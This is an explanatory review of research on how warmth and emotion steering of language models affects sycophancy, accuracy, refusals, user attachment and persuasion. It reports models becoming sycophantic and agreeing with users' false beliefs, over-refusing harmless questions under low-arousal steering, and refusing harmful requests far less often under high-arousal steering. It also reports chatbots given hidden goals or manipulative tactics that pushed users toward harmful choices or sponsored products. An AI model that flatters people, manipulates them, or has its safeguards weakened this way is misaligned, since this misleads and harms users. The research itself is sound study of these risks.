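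Vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination did not reliably make the model attempt persuasion more often, and neither did a vector made from 36 pairs of replies, one attempting persuasion and one not. With the hallucination vector, the model argued for conspiracy theories 28% of the time instead of 24%, but it attempted persuasion slightly less often on matters of opinion and on claims about escaping human control. Applying the vectors at every layer also produced small rises on some topics and small falls on others.

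Fine-tuning had much larger effects. The team trained the model on about a thousand honest arguments for harmless positions, after removing every deceptive one. The model then tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%, and argued for plainly harmful claims in 4%, up from zero. After training on examples of an "evil" character, the rates were 70% for conspiracy theories and 82% for harmful claims.

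The negative result for steering supports only a narrow conclusion, because the team used one small model and few steering strengths, and did not try a warmth vector. The sycophancy vector was also an odd choice, because the simulated user started out doubting the claim and a sycophantic model would agree with those doubts. The experiment still shows that the choice of method matters. Adding a vector at a few layers changed the character's manner without making it argue more, while fine-tuning on harmless material also affected the model's responses on topics that were not in the training data.

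### Warmth brings agreement with it

Steering for warmth has a clearer side effect on sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues ran their steered model through 12 standard tests. Between strengths of −1 and +1, most of its scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy rose steadily, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used only strengths from −1 to +1, so its participants would have met a smaller difference, though probably still a large one.

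The vector made the model much more likely to go along with the user but left its knowledge and reasoning scores about the same. An engineer who checked only those scores would have concluded that the vector was safe.

There are at least two possible reasons. Warmth and agreement may be linked in the model itself, because it learned from text in which friendly people often avoid contradicting each other. Or the relationship-seeking replies used in training may have happened to be more agreeable than the cold ones, and the vector captured that difference too. A company could fix only the second problem with better examples.

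Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the idea that sycophancy and harshness are linked within the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors causally affect sycophancy, and they describe a trade-off between it and harshness. Turning down the emotions that make a model flatter people can therefore make it unkind instead of simply honest. The vectors came from stories about characters' feelings, not from pairs of agreeable and disagreeable replies, so the trade-off is less likely to be an accident of the examples.

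Emotion vectors can affect a model's decisions as well as its apparent mood. The researchers repeatedly gave the model two activities, asked which it would prefer, and turned its answers into ratings using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, being trusted with something important was rated 2,465, and formatting data into tables 1,374.

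The intensity of an emotion matters as well as its kind. Sun and colleagues found that steering models towards higher arousal made them more sycophantic, and steering towards lower arousal made them less so. The effect on refusals was even larger. At the strongest high-arousal setting, Llama 3.1-8B refused only 5% of a set of harmful requests, down from 87%. At the strongest low-arousal setting, it refused 86% of the questions in each of two other test sets, up from 20% and 8%. Those two sets are largely designed to detect models that refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Steering with random vectors had no such effects.

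Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because refusals depend on words such as "sorry" and "can't", while compliant replies depend on words such as "sure". These words differ in pleasantness and intensity, so pushing the model towards one kind of emotional language also changes how likely it is to start with a refusal. A company that made its companion more excitable might weaken its safety training without noticing, and making it soothing might lead it to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a weed.

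### Does warmth itself make a model less accurate?

A sycophantic model agrees with users' mistakes, but warmth might also cause mistakes when the user has expressed no opinion. The main evidence that it does comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026), which used fine-tuning, not steering. The researchers rewrote the chatbots' replies in real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the same content, and trained five models on the result, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

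They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four:

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

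The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for the model and the test. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points presumably describes the worse combinations of model and question, so the average is the safer figure to quote.

The gap between the original and warm models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. People who are upset are also the most likely to want a warm reply.

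Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Most importantly, the team trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'. If training on those conversations were enough to damage a model, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

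In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues responded to the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argued that the training itself, rather than the warmth, made the models less reliable. Fine-tuning a model on long, casual chats can make it worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats, because it moves the model away from that kind of task. To separate the two effects, Shi and colleagues trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on the original replies and compared them with models trained on warm rewrites of those replies.

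Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm rewrites. On the three sets of factual questions that both papers use, accuracy averaged across all three models was 65.7% before training, 59.3% after training on the original replies and 59.8% after training on the warm ones.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller set of training examples that resembled the tests more closely. Models trained on warm answers to these examples lost less than one percentage point on the same factual questions. This is good evidence that a company can train a model to be warm without making it much worse at recalling facts, although practice on similar questions might have offset some of the harm.

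Their results are less reassuring about honesty. One test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. Honesty fell in all three models after they were trained on the better-matched examples with a warm tone throughout, from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. All three were more honest when trained on the same user prompts with a warm tone only for emotional support. Because the style of the answers differed but the prompts did not, it is hard to attribute all of the loss to the wrong kind of training data.

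Prompting is another check, because a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters and so cannot erase anything it has learned. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warm instructions from the earlier study, its score for general knowledge fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring method, which is based on matching wording and could mark down a chatty answer. The same instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its score for medical reasoning.

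The reply offers little evidence on sycophancy, where the original finding was strongest. Before any training, its three models avoided sycophantic answers only 4 to 6% of the time on the test it used, which left almost no room for warmth to make them worse. It found that emotional messages made models somewhat less sycophantic and more honest, contrary to what the *Nature* paper suggests. But those messages lowered accuracy in medical reasoning in five of six cases. In the worst case, Llama sometimes responded to an emotionally worded medical question by suggesting crisis support instead of answering it.

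Most plausibly, fine-tuning itself caused much of the loss of factual accuracy in small models, and warmth causes further errors when a correct answer means contradicting someone. The two teams' main controls still conflict, since cold training did little harm to large models but training on unrewritten replies harmed small ones. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations as the original study, which created more opportunity for their models to lose earlier knowledge. They made two of the three shared question sets multiple choice, which leaves a model less room to soften its answer.

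One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would have the same model rewrite the replies in a single set of conversations in neutral, warm and cold styles. They would train small and large models on each version, then ask them the same questions, with and without the user expressing sadness and mistaken beliefs, and have them answer in free form. Shi and colleagues would be right if the neutral version did as much damage as the warm one in large models, and Ibrahim and colleagues would be right if only the warm version did damage.

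Training data may also matter for safety. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that fine-tuning for warmth makes models easier to talk into producing harmful material, whereas the warm models in the *Nature* study refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang made their models more resistant by changing the training examples so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies. This suggests that at least part of the problem lies in training on conversations where both sides are pleasant.

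A similar approach would help to explain why steered models become more sycophantic. The rise that Kirk and colleagues measured cannot be due to forgetting, because steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Researchers could make a new warmth vector from pairs of replies that both correct the user's mistake, one kindly and one coldly. If sycophancy still rose with the vector's strength, warmth and agreement would be linked in the model itself. If it stayed level, companies could avoid much of the problem by more carefully choosing the example replies used to make the vector.

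## What happens to people who talk to a steered model for a month?

A company could change its chatbot's tone precisely and still have little effect on its users. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect directly in a randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults between April and June 2025.

### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole trial. About 400 people talked to each version of the chatbot.

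They also randomised the subject of the conversations. Half the participants talked about their own lives, choosing from 25 topics on health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policy with the chatbot, which argued for each proposal.

Finally, they randomised whether the chatbot had a memory. For half the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation and the software added the summaries to the chatbot's system prompt, so that it could refer to what they had told it before. For the rest, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations.

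Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about how attached they felt to it. The team paid them £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout rates did not differ between groups.

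In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes with one of the same five versions and answered more questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between their results could have other causes.

Most of the trial's main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones and leave out the unmodified model, whose tone users could more easily change by asking. A company would be more likely to switch from a normal chatbot to a warm one than from a cold one. That change is smaller, and its effects would probably be smaller too.

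### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he barely enjoys any more. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a sociable chatbot might have a mild version of this effect on its users.

The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and how engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported every Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". All these ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

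After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, that lead had shrunk to 4 points. People tiring of the warm versions explains only about half of the change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over 19 sessions, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points in total.

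Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, so they would see the 11-point advantage but not the 4-point one. Kirk and colleagues think this may help explain why assistants have become so sociable.

By contrast, separation distress was 6.0 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and rose faster at higher steering strengths.

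However, most of the increase came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant something different because participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People may have become steadily more attached without noticing until the end, or the question may simply have become sadder. The change in the question's meaning doesn't easily explain why the increase was steeper with the warm versions, because everyone answered the same question, but the statistical evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.027).

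The table shows how much higher the average rating was with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | 11.0 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.3 |
| The AI is likeable | 7.4 |
| Sadness when the conversations end | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
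| The AI is engaging | 5.4 |
| AI assistants really are conscious | 4.9 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| The AI is helpful | 0.2 |

Most of these differences are modest. Six points on a 100-point scale is the difference between marking a slider at 46 and at 52. The last row suggests that the warm chatbot didn't just put people in a generous mood, because then they would probably have rated it as more helpful too.

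Talking about personal matters rather than debating policy raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, more than warmth did. But people found the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful, and their early advantage in engagement disappeared over the month.

Giving the chatbot a memory made surprisingly little difference, though people noticed it. They rated how much the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, and the average was 84 for those whose chatbot had a memory and 33 for the rest. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version gave ratings 13 points higher than the others did, which suggests that a warm manner gives some of the impression of being known.

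### Saying goodbye

People may not report their feelings accurately, so the researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took a little extra time and earned no extra pay.

Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 among those who left at once. This link between people's answers and their actions suggests that the question about sadness measured something real.

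The test is weaker evidence that warmth causes attachment. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting but also fairly common at the coldest, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. Some people probably say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings, perhaps because its farewell was cold.

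Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of people saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. They write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye, but if 44% did so after a month, doubled odds imply about 28% after one session, which makes the month-long group about 1.6 times as likely. That is still a considerable difference, but it comes from comparing the two studies, and the people who completed a month of daily conversations may have been keener on chatbots to begin with.

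### Why the strongest setting was not the most effective

In the trial, engagement, attachment, the view of the chatbot as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. A company that wanted users to become attached would therefore have reason not to make its chatbot as warm as possible.

To describe this pattern, the researchers fitted a curve to each outcome. Leaving out the terms for topic, memory and time, it has the form

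rating = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

where λ is the steering strength and the data determine the values of b. For most outcomes b₁ was positive, so ratings rose as the chatbot got warmer, while b₂ and b₃ were negative and pulled the ratings back down at high strengths. At λ = 0.5, λ² is only a quarter of its value at λ = 1, and λ³ is an eighth, so the downward pull is much weaker there.

The researchers compare the drop at the strongest steering to the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had personal experiences, or is too emotional, may put people off similarly. Incoherent writing probably doesn't explain the drop, because people in the earlier calibration study found the strongly steered replies about as coherent as the others.

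The trial tested no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the peak could be well above or below 0.5. The median 2025 model, at just under 0.3 (plausibly 0.21 to 0.39), was roughly midway between the unmodified model and the peak, although Kirk and colleagues describe it as close to the setting with the greatest impact.

The rise in models' relationship-seeking is more worrying than the level it had reached. Scores were rising by about one point a year, and one unit of steering strength corresponds to about 2.4 points. The typical model was therefore getting warmer by about 0.4 units a year and would have reached a steering strength of 0.5 during 2026 if nothing had changed. This estimate is rough because it combines scores from two different AI graders.

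The curve means that the most effective chatbot for a company is friendly rather than obviously needy, and that most users would find it pleasant and see no reason to complain about it.

The curve also describes averages, and people differ. Before the trial, the researchers classed 56% of participants as enthusiasts and 44% as sceptics, based on their attitudes to human-like AI. Each participant experienced only one setting, so the trial could not show which strength would affect a particular person most. A company that can change the setting for each user could look for that strength.

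### What a month did for people's health

Rising attachment and fading excitement are not bad signs in themselves. Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also wears off in good marriages and friendships as the bond deepens. If there is a difference, it should be that a good relationship improves people's lives.

The team therefore measured depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warmth made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

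These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad, over a month. An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations, for example, would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking about their personal lives with a warm version of the model than with a cold one. This benefit also shrank over the month.

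How worrying the trial is depends largely on how one interprets its health result. The researchers stress that people became more attached to the chatbot even though it did them no measurable good. A defender of companion chatbots could reply that it had not measurably harmed them either, and that the same is true of most hobbies people grow fond of. The trial does not settle this, because it did not measure what people gave up to make time for the chatbot, and at five to ten minutes a day they didn't have to give up much.

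People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. Compared with people from the single-session study, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, while those who debated policy had improved. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something better rather than harm people directly.

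That explanation depends on comparing two studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. There is also an error in the figures for the improvement. The paper gives an estimate of 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but the estimate should be near the middle of the interval.

Other trials have reached different conclusions about loneliness. Fortune (2026) reports on an experiment with 12,365 French adults in which those who had personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks said they had become lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial with 183 people that found no overall effect. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 625 ChatGPT users in which giving up AI assistants for two weeks made people less lonely, although most of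 them had mainly used the assistants for work. Kirk and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, whereas these trials compared using a chatbot with using it less or not at all, so these findings don't contradict their result for warmth.

### One extra case in every 23 people

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so the researchers fitted two straight lines to each person's ratings, one for liking and one for separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

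| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% (engaged) | 13.8% (satisfied) |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (the "dependency" profile) | 18.1% (losing interest) |

They then calculated how much more common the dependency profile was among people who had talked to a warm version. They expressed the result as a "number needed to harm", which medical researchers use for the side effects of drugs. It is the number of people who have to be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

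number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people, about one more had the profile with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the profile, compared with about 21% of those with a cold one.

The number was also 23 for personal topics compared with political ones. It was 11 when people who discussed personal topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, a difference of about 9 percentage points (roughly 27% compared with 18%). The second figure is arguably more relevant to real companion apps, which combine warmth with personal conversation, although hardly anyone choosing such an app is deciding between that and discussing politics with a cold model.

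These results don't show that one in 23 users of a warm chatbot becomes dependent on it. About a fifth of the people who talked to a cold, formal chatbot had the same profile, and nobody would call all of them dependent.

The profile counts only the direction of change. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 5 to 7 would be in the dependency group, despite being barely sad. But a person would count as healthily engaged if they liked the chatbot more each week, even if their sadness rose sharply to 90.

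A warm chatbot could also produce more of these profiles without making anyone dependent. Separation distress rose for 68% of people overall, so whether someone fit the profile depended largely on whether their liking rose or fell. On average, liking for the warm versions started high and drifted down, while the cold versions started low and became better liked. The number 23 may therefore largely reflect the fading novelty described earlier.

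The estimate is also imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the plausible range runs from almost no difference to about 8 percentage points, or one extra case in every 12 people. The researchers got a p-value of 0.025 using a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A test for a change in either direction would have given 0.05, the usual threshold. The evidence for the combined figure of 11 is stronger, at p = 0.002.

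Psychologists normally use "dependence" to mean something more serious. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

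Kirk and colleagues note that severe dependence involves continuing despite harm, which they did not find. They add that larger doses of an addictive drug usually make dependence worse, whereas their strongest setting put people off. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities.

Summaries can make the trial sound more dramatic than it was. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) said that "people actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less", but participants only rated how likely they were to seek it in future.

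### A friend that might be conscious

The largest effect in the trial was on how people saw the chatbot. On a scale from tool to friend, participants rated warm versions 14.5 points closer to friend, although the average participant still considered the chatbot more of a tool. This view formed within the first week and then stayed about the same.

Talking to a warm version for a month also made AI assistants in general seem more conscious to people, by 11.0 points. It made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI assistants really are conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain, by 4.9 points, though most participants still thought they are not conscious.

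This is a striking effect for one number in a company's software. The warm and cold versions were the same Meta model with the same parameters, so differences in training cannot explain the difference in people's beliefs. A company that made its chatbot warmer to sell subscriptions could unintentionally change its customers' views on whether machines have feelings.

In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on people's belief that AI is conscious (0.9 points) or their intention to seek AI companionship (1.3 points). Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that changing such beliefs and intentions requires repeated conversations.

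Timing is another possible explanation. People in the month-long trial answered these questions on the day of their last conversation, while people in the single-session study answered them about a month after their only one. A single conversation might have had an effect that wore off in the meantime. If so, the effects of a month of conversations might wear off too. The researchers could have tested this by also asking the single-session group these questions on the day of their conversation, and asking the month-long group again a month after their last one.

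*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even* (2026), which includes a 28-day trial with 981 people, provides some support for a real change in preferences. It reports that emotional support from an AI changes people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it. One question asked whether people would rather discuss a significant emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI companion. Like the intentions that Kirk and colleagues measured, answers to such a question are weaker evidence than an action such as downloading an app.

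### From a paid trial to a commercial product

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether warmth makes people come back or stay longer, which a company would want to know. The trial can't show much about this because the researchers set the schedule for using the chatbot and paid participants to keep to it.

A commercial product could have stronger effects in some respects. The chatbot in the trial had no sales target and sent no notifications, and there was no reason for it to make anyone feel guilty for leaving. Participants spent less than four hours in total on their 20 daily conversations, and some companion app users might spend longer than that in a single day. The participants were a cross-section of adults, most of whom had never used AI for companionship, so the averages are weak evidence about people who are isolated or unwell.

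The model, Llama 3.1, was also far from the best available. Meta released it in 2024, and it talked to participants only in text. Some of the boredom that set in over the month may have come from the model's limited conversation. A newer model with a voice and a better sense of humour might stay interesting for longer.

Other features of the trial could have exaggerated the effects. Every Friday, participants answered a question about how sad they were to stop talking to the chatbot, which may have encouraged them to think of it as something they could miss. Everyone answered the same questions, so this can't easily explain the differences between the warm and cold versions, but it could have raised attachment overall. And people outside a study can switch to another chatbot when one bores them.

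It is also unclear how much of the effect came from warmth itself. The vector also raised sycophancy, so the warm versions agreed with people more. Feeling understood was among the largest effects in the trial, and agreement can make people feel understood. A further trial could separate the two by using a vector that makes the chatbot warmer but no more sycophantic.

Some of the missing evidence on behaviour may already exist. Each week, participants also talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they were willing to continue with the study. Kirk and colleagues kept the results of those conversations for a separate paper.

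## Do warmth and emotional appeals change beliefs and decisions?

Besides attachment, a company may want its users to change their opinions, pick a particular product or hand over money. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot once.

Those experiments measure three outcomes. An opinion changes if someone rates a policy 50 out of 100 before a conversation and 60 after it. A decision changes if someone ends up choosing a different investment fund. Compliance means doing what the chatbot asks, such as signing a petition, donating or buying. Someone can come to agree that a charity does good work but still give it nothing, and a long-standing supporter can give for the first time without any change of opinion.

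The researchers used written instructions to control their chatbots' manner, so their results apply to steering vectors only to the extent that the two methods produce similar replies.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They use "steering" to mean written instructions of this kind.

Participants first gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges while it argued for a side the researchers had picked. In one version, the system prompt listed manipulative tactics for the model to use. In the other, the prompt contained a hidden goal but no tactics, and forbade the model to deceive or invent facts.

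Everyone then gave their view again and was asked to do two things, one of which would cost them money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a non-profit. In finance they could invest a bonus in a fund, and in health they could swap one for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements.

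| Subject | Opinions, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions | More people signed a petition, with no detectable change in donations |
| Finance | Both versions changed more opinions, and the manipulative one was better at strengthening existing views | More people invested their bonus, with no detectable change in requests for advice |
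| Health | The manipulative version reversed more opinions, while the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No detectable change |

An AI grader then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. Yet the model with manipulative instructions did not change significantly more opinions or collect significantly more signatures.

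One explanation is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it attacked other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. If those links are causal, a model that used all these tactics would find its appeals to fear and guilt offsetting some of the gains from the others. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did.

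The links may not be causal, because the model chose when to use each tactic. It might have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Both versions also argued for one side at length, and those arguments may have produced most of the effect.

The finding that manipulation added nothing holds best for public policy. In health, only the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards did. The researchers didn't count the tactics used in the health conversations, so it isn't clear whether emotional ones were responsible.

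*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, illustrates harmful manipulation with an AI that uses fear to push someone into a bad health decision. In the experiments, the model had the least influence on health, and in the policy conversations the use of fear was associated with less change. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

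Conversations can affect people's opinions and actions differently. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to agree to the requests, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less.

### A friendly tone that weakened the argument

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth more directly. In their study, 407 people in the UK read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Each person said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Participants then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

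The assistant drew on the same counterarguments for everyone, and the researchers varied only how it presented them. A warm assistant praised the participant's questions and used emojis. A "contextualised" one explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both features and some got neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only contextualisation made it about 7 points less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

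The assistant influenced many decisions, but its tone didn't detectably change how many. Among people who had approved the budget at first, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Yazan and colleagues call these reversals reliance, because people followed the assistant over the experts.

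Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have revealed an intent to persuade and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. People who trusted its competence more moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it moved less. But they answered the trust questions after making their decisions, so their answers can't establish that trust influenced those decisions.

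The result for warmth is fragile. Warmth had a standardised effect of 0.15, while the experiment had a good chance of detecting effects of 0.20 or larger. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, although warmth had changed both.

Emojis and "Great question" are also a superficial kind of warmth. Participants already rated the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so there was limited room to add more. The experiment is decent evidence that a friendly tone doesn't automatically make advice more convincing, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that remembers a user's bad week and asks how she is coping.

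### Facts, stories and listening

Experiments on political opinion have been far larger. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies.

The models moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a control group, when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to provide facts and evidence. Deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judgement) and moral reframing (tying an argument to values the listener already holds) depend more on rapport and values, and both did worse than the simple instruction.

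Personalisation made little difference. Giving a model information about the user, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added an average of 0.43 points. No method added more than one point.

The amount of information mattered more. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

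The team also optimised models for persuasion by training a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about a seventh of the gain, so the chosen replies must also have been better in other ways, possibly including tone.

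A later comparison with skilled human persuaders also suggests that AI persuades through information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

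The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters', sent at about the same speed, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100. But their ratings of how well the other side understood them also fell, by 7 points, so the restriction reduced rapport as well as information.

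The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have used stories where facts looked unlikely to work. Still, there is no sign here that experts know an emotional technique that persuades better than facts and that machines lack.

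### Decisions when the chatbot has a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people worked through imaginary decisions with help from an AI assistant. Some decisions were financial, such as which product to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional cases, the harmful options included blaming oneself.

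The researchers used three assistants. One tried to help, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics such as charm and guilt trips. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Type of decision | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
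| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which leaves the conclusion the same.)

Giving the assistant a hidden goal caused a great deal of harm, and adding a list of emotional tactics didn't increase it. This suggests that a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get such results. It doesn't prove that emotional tactics are useless, because the assistant without the list was still free to charm and flatter people.

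When the assistant with the list advised on emotional decisions, it tried to make the person feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%. Most people who talked to a manipulative assistant still called it helpful. Participants making emotional decisions were less likely than those making financial ones to mention that the assistant might have an ulterior motive, although nobody asked them directly. The decisions were hypothetical, so following bad advice had no consequences for participants.

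*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had slightly more realistic stakes. Its 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

Instructing a chatbot to promote sponsored books affected people's choices much more than the conversational format did. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. The figure was similar, at 26.8%, when a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote them.

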